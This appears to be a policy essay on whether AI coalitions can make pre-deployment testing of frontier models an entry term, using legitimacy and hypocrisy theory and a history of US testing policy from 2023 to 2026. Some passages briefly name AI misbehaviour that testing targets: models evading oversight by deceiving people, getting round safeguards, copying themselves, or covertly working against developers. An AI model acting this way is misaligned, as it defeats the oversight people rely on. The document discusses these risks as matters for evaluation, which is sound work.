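# Testing conditions for joining AI coalitions, and founders who loosen their own testing

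## What a testing condition is and who would set it

Pre-deployment testing checks an artificial intelligence model for dangerous capabilities or failures before its developer releases it. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and most of the leading companies are in the United States. Since late 2023, a few governments have also run their own tests on some of these models.

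Some proposals would turn that practice into an entry requirement. Here, a coalition is a limited group of states that cooperate on AI and decide who may join them. The founders are the states that set its entry terms, and a candidate is a state that is considering joining or that the founders have asked to join. A testing condition is one possible entry term, under which a candidate can join only if it has frontier models tested before release. The candidate can run the tests itself or make its companies submit to tests run by someone else.

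The United States and the United Kingdom are the obvious founders. TIME reported that both announced a government testing institute at the same summit in November 2023, and other countries followed. Both institutes have since changed their names and, to a disputed extent, their purposes. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by November 2026. A founder applies a double standard if it requires candidates to meet a term that it does not meet itself. Whether these two founders would do so depends on what "testing" means.

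### What happens in a test

The test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 is a useful case because the two institutes ran it together and published a fair amount about it. They had the model because OpenAI gave it to them. In August 2024, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had signed memoranda promising the American institute access to new models before and after release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that these memoranda had no legal force.

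The institutes describe the work in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent body. Their staff had access to the model for a limited period. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the American cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological ones. The testers graded the model's answers to questions and had it work as an agent, using software tools to complete a task in a virtual environment. A scientific expert also watched it operate and probed what it could and could not do.

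The scores are only meaningful in comparison with other models' scores, so the testers also ran four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American team found that o1 solved 45% and the best older model 35%, a gap of four challenges. The British team used a different set of 47 challenges, most of them private. At the level it labelled "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 trailed the best older model, solving 36% against 46%. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and they labelled all their findings preliminary.

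The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. This is a general weakness of such tests, which can show that a model has an ability but may miss one because of a poor set-up.

The risks governments usually name are cyber capability, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. Ministers at a 2024 summit in Seoul described the misuse risk as a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Loss of control means that a model evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying itself without permission. UK AISI lists cyber, chemical and biological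 misuse, autonomous capabilities and the strength of safeguards among the things it evaluates. The published o1 work dealt with loss of control only indirectly, through tests of how well the model did software engineering and AI development.

Testing for loss of control probably requires deeper access than a few weeks with a finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators. Depending on what each evaluation needs, it offered them unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, one of the four, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The evaluators work under contract with OpenAI and were not sent by any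 government.

The memorandum gave the American institute no legal power to hold o1 back after a bad result. The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the release on 5 December 2024 and published an overview on 18 December. Company pledges are somewhat firmer. In Seoul, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). But each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

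The strictest version is release gate regulation, a term Belfield (2024) used in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A regulator uses independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release. If the tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

### How testing became an international aim

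Governments first took up testing as a shared aim at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, on the companies that build the models.

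On the second day a smaller group met, made up of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, without China. Government testing as a common policy began with the British chair's statement of that session, *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results, where they safely could, with other countries where a model would be in use. But each government would act under its own law, and it would work with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which is the first hint of conditions for joining.

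Britain and South Korea co-chaired the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ten countries and the European Union from the Bletchley testing session affirmed that cooperation on safety science should rest on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and said they aimed to build an international network. A candidate might later cite the word "reciprocity" to complain that its testing was one-sided.

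The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a weaker statement. The Bletchley group had talked of seeing that external evaluations happen, while the ministers talked of "promoting credible external evaluations", and only for models that could pose severe risks. Their statement was the broadest agreement on external testing from the two summits and also the weakest, but this is thin evidence of a retreat, since a group nearly three times the size will usually settle for less.

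The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose institute became chair. The members' mission statement described the Network as a forum for technical expertise. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but these criteria do not require anyone to carry out an assessment.

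Before the meeting, testers from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They tested its general academic knowledge, whether it invented facts, and its performance across languages, so the trial was more practice in joint testing than a search for dangerous capabilities. Its main lesson was that small differences in method can change the results. This is a problem for anyone writing a testing condition, because two states could test the same model in good faith and reach different verdicts.

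### Does any existing body require it?

No body that states have set up to cooperate on AI requires testing as a binding term of membership. The Network is the closest in subject. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the Seoul statement on which the Network is based. The American government then confirmed Kenya, which had not signed the statement, as the final member for the time being. Having a suitable institute may have played a part in the choice of members. The launch announcement doesn't make membership depend on whether a state has its frontier models tested, and most members had few or none to test. The Network, which has since been renamed, finished its first guidance document in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions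 in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the document consists of recommendations to outside evaluators.

Two declarations from the autumn of 2026 use language closer to a testing condition. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Nine more countries soon signed, but according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong : AI incident reporting is one way*, the United States and China did not. The call is for companies to be required to test models before deployment, and states can sign it without proving anything first.

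Then, in November, a smaller set of governments and several AI companies issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing. The American and Chinese governments have not signed, though the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* described it as non-binding.

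The European Union is a partial exception. A state that joins must adopt EU law, which now includes the AI Act's duties for developers of the largest models. But the EU is not an AI coalition in the sense used here, and nobody has proposed admitting or refusing a country because of its model testing.

The testing condition is therefore still a proposal. Belfield's version shows how strong such a condition could be. He imagined an international agency that certifies each state's domestic AI rules, and an agreement under which states without a certificate could not import the most advanced AI chips. He expected such institutions to take years or decades. His plan also needs regulation in Washington and London to grow stricter over time. He wrote in September 2024, when he could still describe frontier regulation as settled government policy in both capitals.

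### Six features of a testing regime

A testing regime is all of a state's rules, bodies and agreements for testing frontier models. Regimes can differ on six features, and a founder can be strict on one and lax on another, so we learn very little about a state's testing from knowing only that it has a regime.

The first is which risks the tests cover. The o1 tests covered cyber capabilities, biological capabilities and AI development. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the current American scheme, under an executive order of June 2026, covers only cyber capabilities.

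A testing condition also specifies which models and developers it covers. A common approach is to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and when Belfield wrote, the widely used figure was 10^26 operations. The American scheme instead uses a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

A test that begins a week before launch leaves the developer little time to fix problems. Under the American scheme, developers are asked for up to 30 days of access before a model goes to its first outside users. Belfield would start earlier, with a risk assessment before training.

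Obligation is how binding the testing requirement is, which depends on whether it comes from a statute, a memorandum or a promise. It is separate from the fifth feature, the consequences of a bad result, because a law can force a company to submit its model for testing and still leave the company free to release it whatever the testers find.

The last feature is openness about the criteria and the results. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable. UK AISI did not publish its biological findings on o1, and Canada's institute, in a piece that otherwise favours maximum transparency, advises evaluators to withhold test material on weapons and hacking because it could help attackers or leak into the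 training data of later models. A secret pass mark is harder to defend, because candidates need to know what standard they have to meet.

The invented example below shows how the features work together. A coalition asks a candidate with one frontier developer to accept the term in the second column, while a founder with four such developers behaves as described in the third.

| Feature | Entry term | Founder's own practice | Does the founder meet it? |
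| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control | Cyber only | No |
| Models and developers covered | Every frontier model from every domestic developer | All four developers submit their frontier models | Yes |
| Timing | 30 days before release | 30 days before release | Yes |
| Obligation | A statute | Voluntary agreements | No |
| Consequences of a bad result | The government can delay release | The developer reads the findings and decides | No |
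| Openness | Public criteria, public summary of results | Public criteria, public summary of results | Yes |

The founder meets three of the six requirements. If the candidate complains, the founder can truthfully reply that it tests every frontier model, on time and in the open. The candidate still has the stronger argument, because two of those three claims are true only while four companies keep volunteering, whereas the candidate would have to pass a law.

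## Theory: when a founder's double standard weakens a condition

A candidate that accuses a founder of hypocrisy may mean that testing is a bad requirement, that this founder has no right to impose it, or that nobody will enforce it. One of these complaints can be right while the others are wrong. Suppose a founder stops having its own companies' models tested for biological misuse but still requires such tests of candidates. The requirement is still sound if the tests are as useful as before, but the founder may have lost its standing, or entitlement, to impose it. The requirement's credibility depends on whether candidates expect the founder to turn away a state that skips the tests.

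The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. A founder could make the condition more credible by refusing one unqualified candidate, but it would remain just as hypocritical. Resuming its own tests would restore its standing to demand testing from others, but would not help if the condition required the wrong tests.

### Whether the term is a legitimate rule

A useful term can still be a poor rule if nobody can tell what it requires, or if it binds some states and spares others for no reason. The international lawyer Thomas Franck developed a test for rules in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) and restated it in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*. For Franck, legitimacy is whatever leads people to believe that a rule is fair because officials made it and apply it by the right process. He thought this belief was especially important between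 states, because so little force is available to compel them. He named four properties that strengthen it: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

Determinacy is clarity about what a rule requires. A 1958 treaty set the edge of a country's continental shelf at a depth of 200 metres, or further out wherever the seabed's resources could be exploited, so the limit moved with drilling technology. A 1982 convention replaced this with measured distances and depths. Franck argued that vague rules like the 1958 one make it easier to justify non-compliance. A term that requires states to have models "tested before release" has the same weakness. A founder could drop every test except the cyber ones and still claim to meet it, and a candidate could then make the same claim. Under a precise term, the founder could still cut its tests but would have to admit that it no longer complied.

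Symbolic validation comes from signs that a rule has authority, such as ceremony, pedigree and age. When Iran's government encouraged the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Security Council and the International Court of Justice defended the old rule that protects diplomats. A testing condition could not count on that kind of support, because government testing is only a few years old. Much of its pedigree comes from the British and American institutes, so a founder that cuts back its institute removes much of the little authority the condition has inherited.

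A double standard probably does most harm to a condition's coherence. A coherent rule treats like cases alike, and its exceptions follow a general principle that fits the rule's purpose. Franck's invented example of an incoherent rule is a debt relief plan that forgives the loans of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. World trade rules forbid favouring one trading partner over another, but they let rich countries give poorer ones better access to their markets. Franck accepted this exception because it serves the rules' aim of increasing trade for all. A coalition could similarly exempt states that have no frontier developers, since they have nothing to test. Exempting the founders would work against the testing condition's purpose, because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

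Adherence is the link between a rule and the higher rules about how states make, interpret and apply rules. A founder's lapse affects this link only if the founder also changes or waives the term outside the agreed procedure. Adherence also affects which excuses the founder can offer. In 1988 the International Court of Justice considered an American statute that required the closure of the Palestinian observer mission at the United Nations, in conflict with a treaty between the United States and the UN. The Court held that international law prevails over domestic law. If a treaty bound the founders to test, a change of domestic policy would not excuse a lapse either. The existing declarations and memoranda are not legally binding, so a founder can change its policy without breaching a legal obligation.

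### Whether the coalition deserves support

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, asked when an international body has the right to make rules. They faulted Franck for not distinguishing whether people believe a rule or its maker is legitimate from whether it really is. On their account, a legitimate institution gives states a moral reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has this kind of reason to follow even the silly ones. A coalition most needs candidates to have such a reason when they think the founders have picked the wrong tests.

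Buchanan and Keohane proposed three substantive criteria. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, by which they chiefly meant violations of human rights. It should provide benefits that states could not get otherwise, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more. It should also have integrity, which it lacks if there is "a pattern of egregious disparity" between its performance and the procedures or goals it professes.

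Weaker testing by a founder is not a serious injustice in this sense. It does reduce the coalition's benefit, if that benefit is fewer untested models reaching the world, and the reduction is large when the founder is home to most of the developers. Integrity is harder to judge. One of Buchanan and Keohane's examples is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which, according to research by Randall Stone, relaxed enforcement of its own lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The IMF itself failed to apply its rules, whereas a founder is only one member of a coalition.

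Much therefore depends on what the coalition has promised. If it has declared that all members test their frontier models and then exempts a founder, it fails by its own standard. If it requires tests only of newcomers, it is following its own rules, and critics have to object that the rules are incoherent. But if it also says it aims to keep untested models off the market, exempting the founders would predictably defeat that goal, and Buchanan and Keohane would presume the coalition illegitimate.

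They would let a founder rebut that presumption. An institution, on their account, has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the criteria it satisfies. In extraordinary circumstances, one without integrity might still be legitimate if there were no acceptable alternative to it and it had the resources and political will to correct the fault. A founder could use this to defend an imperfect coalition that was the only one available, but the defence gets weaker the longer the founder leaves the faults in its own testing uncorrected.

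Candidates often cannot tell how far a founder's testing has weakened, because the criteria or the results are secret. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a persistent refusal to disclose is itself a reason to presume an institution illegitimate. The unpublished White House framework and the classified benchmark invite the same suspicion. A candidate can therefore discount a founder's tests without first proving that they are weak.

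A founder also could not defend the condition simply by saying that the candidate agreed to it. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak state hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would seriously harm it. The same would apply to a candidate that stood to lose its chip imports under Belfield's proposal.

### Who may make the demand

Standing depends on who makes the demand, and philosophers have studied it mostly in connection with blame. G. A. Cohen opened *Casting the First Stone* (2006) with the Israeli ambassador to the United Kingdom, who had said on BBC radio that no Palestinian grievance could justify deliberate attacks on civilians. Cohen thought this condemnation was out of place. He argued that critics can lose the right to condemn an act if they have done something comparable or if they share responsibility for the act itself. A founder could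 lose it in the first way by leaving its own companies' models untested, and in the second if one of those companies released an untested model that a candidate's developer then adapted and released.

In 2010, R. Jay Wallace offered a general explanation of what is wrong with hypocrisy. He argued that we all have an interest in being safe from moral criticism. Hypocrites protect themselves from it while exposing others to it, and so treat other people's interests as less important than their own, which violates the equality of persons.

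Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), agreed with Wallace that the problem with hypocritical blame is rooted in equality. But they thought his reasoning was too narrow, because people can blame hypocritically in private, without the other person ever knowing or suffering. In their main example, Jeff and Kate have both cheated on the entrance test for American law schools, and Jeff reproaches Kate for it. She deserves blame, but she can reasonably ask who he is to blame her.

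For Fritz and Miller, hypocrites have broken a norm and are now disposed to blame others but not themselves for breaking it, with no good reason for the difference. Having cheated is therefore not enough to make Jeff a hypocrite, and he would keep his standing to blame others if he also blamed himself. A past failure of self-criticism does not count against someone forever, since people change.

They argue from this that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. Anyone with such a disposition implicitly rejects the impartiality of morality, and therefore also the equality of persons, from which impartiality follows. But the equality of persons is what gives people the right to blame one another, so the hypocrite forfeits that right.

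Fritz and Miller offered the argument in answer to Macalester Bell, who had pointed out that people blame in mean, petty and arrogant ways without losing the right to blame, and saw no reason to treat hypocrisy differently. The last step looks the weakest, because a thief who has no respect for property does not obviously lose the title to his own house. Fritz and Miller answered critics in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame* (2019), and *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) tries to rebut three challenges to the approach.

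A government that sets an entry term may not be blaming the candidate, since blame implies wrongdoing and a candidate without a testing regime may have done nothing wrong. The founder can present the term as an exchange in which it shares its test results with states that test. It can then require testing without doing any itself and not be a hypocrite, just as a landlord can charge rent without paying it. But an exchange gives the candidate no reason to comply beyond the reward, so a founder that presents the term this way gives up its claim to legitimacy. If it instead says that every responsible state must test its models, it asserts a duty that binds the founder too, and its own lapse is then as awkward as Jeff's.

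The premise about equality carries over fairly well. Franck counted the equality of states among the basic rules of the international community, and the UN Charter affirms it. States can still accept unequal terms by treaty, so equality does not rule out a one-sided coalition, but it does count against a founder that asserts a general duty and exempts itself.

The premise about dispositions is harder to transfer to governments. A government does not feel guilt, and the government that weakens a testing regime may not be the one that proposed the condition. The nearest equivalent is how a founder's rules treat its own failures. A founder that reports a lapse, sets a date for repairing it and accepts the suspension that any other member would face does roughly what Jeff does when he blames himself. On Fritz and Miller's account, it could keep its standing even while its testing is deficient.

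Isserow and Klein's account in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017) needs less adjustment to fit rule-setting. They describe hypocrites as people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority, which is a status within a community. A founder that sets terms for others claims authority even if it blames no one. On this view, a hypocritical founder loses the deference it would otherwise receive, and its opinion about which tests matter counts for less.

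A founder could reply that a candidate that tests nothing is in no position to complain. *Casting the first stone*, a reply to Cohen that shares its main title with his paper, made a similar argument against him. It argued that his condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger, so he had no standing to voice it. The founder's reply mostly misses the point, because the candidate objects that the founder demands testing the founder does not do itself, and a state that makes no such demand of others is not guilty of the same fault.

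Even a successful complaint about standing counts only against the critic it targets. Kate still cheated, and a third student who had not cheated could reproach her. Similarly, a member state whose own developers submit to tests could make the founder's demand of the candidate without hypocrisy.

### Whether the candidate complies anyway

A candidate can think a founder thoroughly hypocritical and still pay for the tests because it wants to join the coalition. In *Governance by conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier reported that their external incentives model best explained how Central and Eastern European countries adopted European Union rules before joining. They also reported that the EU's influence varied with how credible its conditions were and how difficult they were to meet domestically.

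Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restated the model. The EU offers a state a reward for meeting a condition and usually just withholds the reward if the state fails to meet it. The state complies if the benefit exceeds the cost. Compliance is more likely when the reward is large and close, the condition is clear, and domestic costs are low. The state must also believe that the EU will give the reward if it complies and withhold it if it doesn't.

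They state the model in words, and a simple inequality captures its core. Let B be the benefit of membership to the candidate and C the cost of complying, in the same units. Let p be the chance of admission if the candidate complies and q the chance if it does not, both as the candidate sees them. A candidate that complies pays C whether or not the coalition then admits it, so its expected gain is pB − C. A candidate that does not comply can expect qB. It therefore complies when

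pB − C > qB,

which rearranges to

(p − q)B > C.

A believable promise means a high p, and a believable threat means a low q. The gap between them is how much complying raises the candidate's chances of admission. If the coalition admits everyone, the gap is zero, and even an enormous benefit will not induce the candidate to comply.

The table uses illustrative units. Each of the last three rows changes one number from the starting case.

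| Case | p | q | B | C | (p − q)B | Expected gain from complying | Expected gain from not complying | Does the candidate comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Threat weakens | 0.9 | 0.7 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Benefit shrinks | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Cost rises | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | No |

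In the starting case, the candidate keeps complying until q reaches 0.6, B falls to about 4.3, or C reaches 7, with the other numbers fixed. A small lapse by a founder may therefore not change the candidate's decision.

A lapse could raise q in several ways. A founder that has stopped testing for biological misuse may find it embarrassing to refuse a candidate over the same omission, and it may no longer employ people who can judge the candidate's tests. Candidates may also conclude that the founder does not care much about testing. But a founder that has lapsed can still enforce the condition strictly. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that a threat is more credible the less the stronger side would gain from admitting the other, so a powerful founder might readily turn away a small state. The IMF's conduct suggests that q could also be higher for friends of a powerful member than for other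 candidates.

When a founder tests less, the benefit B to members falls if part of it comes from the founder's testing, such as shared results or trained staff. If the main benefit is access to advanced chips, B would hardly change even if the founder stopped testing.

The cost C is political as well as financial. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier count the votes and coalition partners a government might lose, and resistance from groups that can block a change. A candidate's developers will object more strongly to compulsory tests if their American competitors face none, and they may lose customers to those competitors if testing delays their releases. If the founder's institute was going to train the candidate's testers, cutting the institute would also make a testing body more expensive to build.

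A lapse can also lower p if the candidate suspects that a founder that dropped its own commitments will drop its promise to admit the candidate. In the starting case, the candidate would stop complying once p fell to 0.5.

The founder's example can also lead more states to meet the condition while testing less. If it suggests that a few cyber tests are enough, the condition becomes easier to meet.

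If a founder's lapse changes none of the four quantities, the candidate's calculation stays the same and it still complies. This could happen if an independent secretariat decided on admission, the reward was chips, and the candidate's only developer already paid for outside tests. The EU's record is consistent with this. It applied its political conditions to neighbouring states inconsistently, but *European Neighborhood Policy* attributes the conditions' failure mainly to weak incentives and high domestic costs. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) found strong effects where the EU offered membership.

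This kind of compliance may not last. Buchanan and Keohane note that self-interest shifts with circumstances, whereas moral reasons can keep support steady. Once a coalition has admitted a state, it can no longer use admission as leverage, so it must rely on the threat of expulsion or on the state's own belief that testing is worthwhile.

### The reply that testing protects the candidate

A founder accused of hypocrisy can answer that the candidate should test anyway. A model that helps someone attack the candidate's hospitals is just as dangerous whatever the founder does at home, and a government that skips tests out of resentment mainly endangers its own citizens. This is the founder's best answer, and it is largely right about the soundness of testing.

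Let S be the safety that the candidate gains from its own testing, in the same units as B. The candidate now complies when (p − q)B + S > C. In the case where q had risen to 0.7, the left side was 2 and C was 3. If S is 2, the left side becomes 4 and the candidate complies despite the weak threat. If S is 0.5, the left side is 2.5 and the candidate still refuses.

But the reply proves less than a founder needs. If S is greater than C, the candidate has reason to test without any coalition, and the condition is unnecessary. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier originally assumed that EU conditions always had some drawback for a candidate's government, because otherwise it would have adopted the rules unprompted. They later allowed that a government may welcome a condition that helps it push a reform it already wants past domestic opponents. A testing condition could similarly help a government whose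 developers resist tests. But having a reason to test doesn't give a candidate a reason to accept the founder's version of testing. It might do better with its own evaluators and list of risks, and without showing its companies' models to a foreign agency.

The size of S also depends on what the founder does. Suppose an American company has released an untested model that gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the candidate's tests then lead it to hold back an equally capable domestic model, the attacker can use the American one. The tests would still guard against some dangers, such as the developer losing control of the model, but would do little against misuse. The effect reverses if the candidate tests every frontier model sold in its market, including imports. The less the founder tests, the more the candidate gains by testing those models itself, provided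 it can get access to them before release. So a lapsed founder can make the reply most forcefully when the term covers imported models, which would mean asking its own companies to submit to the candidate's tests.

The founder's reasons for cutting back matter too. The founder has more frontier developers and more testing experience than almost any candidate, so if it decided that the tests catch too little to justify the delay, a candidate should take that seriously as evidence that S is small. If it cut back because its companies lobbied or because it feared falling behind a rival, the lapse is weak evidence about whether testing works, and the founder's reply still holds. To tell these cases apart, a candidate has to look at what the founder changed and the reasons officials gave.

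## Official records: how United States testing changed, 2023 to 2026

American officials have changed their testing regime many times since 2023, weakening it in some ways and strengthening it in others. They revoked the order it grew out of and twice renamed the institute that runs the tests. They also signed agreements with more companies and, in June 2026, made a developer withdraw two of its models. A candidate would be wrong to accuse the United States of giving up testing, but could more credibly say that the country has never bound itself to the kind of testing a coalition might require.

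### The first institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. The order's one compulsory element relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry. It required companies that trained the largest models to report to the government, including the results of their own safety tests, though they did not have to hand over the models.

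The US AI Safety Institute began work inside NIST soon afterwards. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes its job as assessing the risks of AI, publishing safety benchmarks and bringing interested parties together in a consortium. It could test models only with the companies' consent, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave in the August 2024 memoranda. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies two gaps in those memoranda, which made no provision for the public to see the tests and left out the other frontier developers. The institute published its overview of the o1 tests even though the memoranda did not require it to.

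### What the 2025 renaming dropped and kept

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This ended the duty to report, but the institute and its memoranda remained in place.

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to impose standards, so his promise changed less than it appeared to.

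CAISI's list of tasks no longer included the word "safety" or the earlier aim of setting standards to make models transparent, robust and reliable. It was also given new tasks: assessing foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors (hidden features that let someone else control or corrupt a system) and helping to prevent what the administration saw as overregulation by foreign governments.

But Lutnick kept most of what a tester needs. According to Investing News Network, CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also help companies write voluntary standards on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the misuse of chemicals, three of the risks ministers had named in Seoul. The omission of loss of control from this list matters, though the o1 tests had barely covered that risk either.

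Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI kept evaluating models and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding AI up. Its example of the continued testing is CAISI's published evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation suited CAISI's new mission, but it would not reassure a candidate much, since a government can more easily publish the faults of a rival's models than those of its own companies' models.

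### The return to testing in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with such agreements to five. It had already renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Meta, which also builds large models, was not among the five.

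NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes testing that in some respects goes deeper than anything the institute had described in 2024. Developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about the danger if someone gets around them. Experts from several agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings, whereas in June 2025 Lutnick had spoken of unclassified evaluations.

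CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is the strongest official evidence that testing continued after the renaming, but the total includes evaluations done after a model's release, and CAISI did not say how many took place after June 2025, how many concerned Chinese models, or how long any of them took. A quick check of a model that anyone could already download would count the same as an examination lasting several weeks.

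The agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance, which would require developers to get the government's consent before releasing new models. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had recently taken over from Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 fell well short of requiring pre-clearance. Infighting over how restrictive and compulsory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks. An earlier draft had reportedly given the government 90 days to review a model, but the final order allowed up to 30.

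Under the official text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies first develop a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities. They then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

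A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and put it on sale on 1 November, government testers could have it from 1 September. That would be two months before the public, a long time by the standards of the o1 tests. But the developer could also hand it over on 29 September and still comply with the order.

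The order has no provision for a bad test result. Trump did not give any official the power to delay a release, and he added a clause stating that the section does not authorise any compulsory licence, pre-clearance or permit for new models. A developer that never asks whether its model is covered breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear who would do much of the technical work.

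The order also moved CAISI away from the centre of the government's testing. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the design of the scheme. They consult several other bodies, including Commerce through the director of NIST, but the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce on which models are covered. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

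### Reports that stopped and a framework nobody published

The same Journal report appeared a week after Trump signed the order and relied on unnamed sources. According to the report, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing and share its findings inside the government. A White House spokeswoman did not explain the pause to the Journal, saying only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

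If the pause was meant to last only until the new scheme was ready, it should have ended in August. That month members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The long gap in publication makes the Journal's account more believable, although that account relied on anonymous sources, and suggests that the word "pause" understated what happened.

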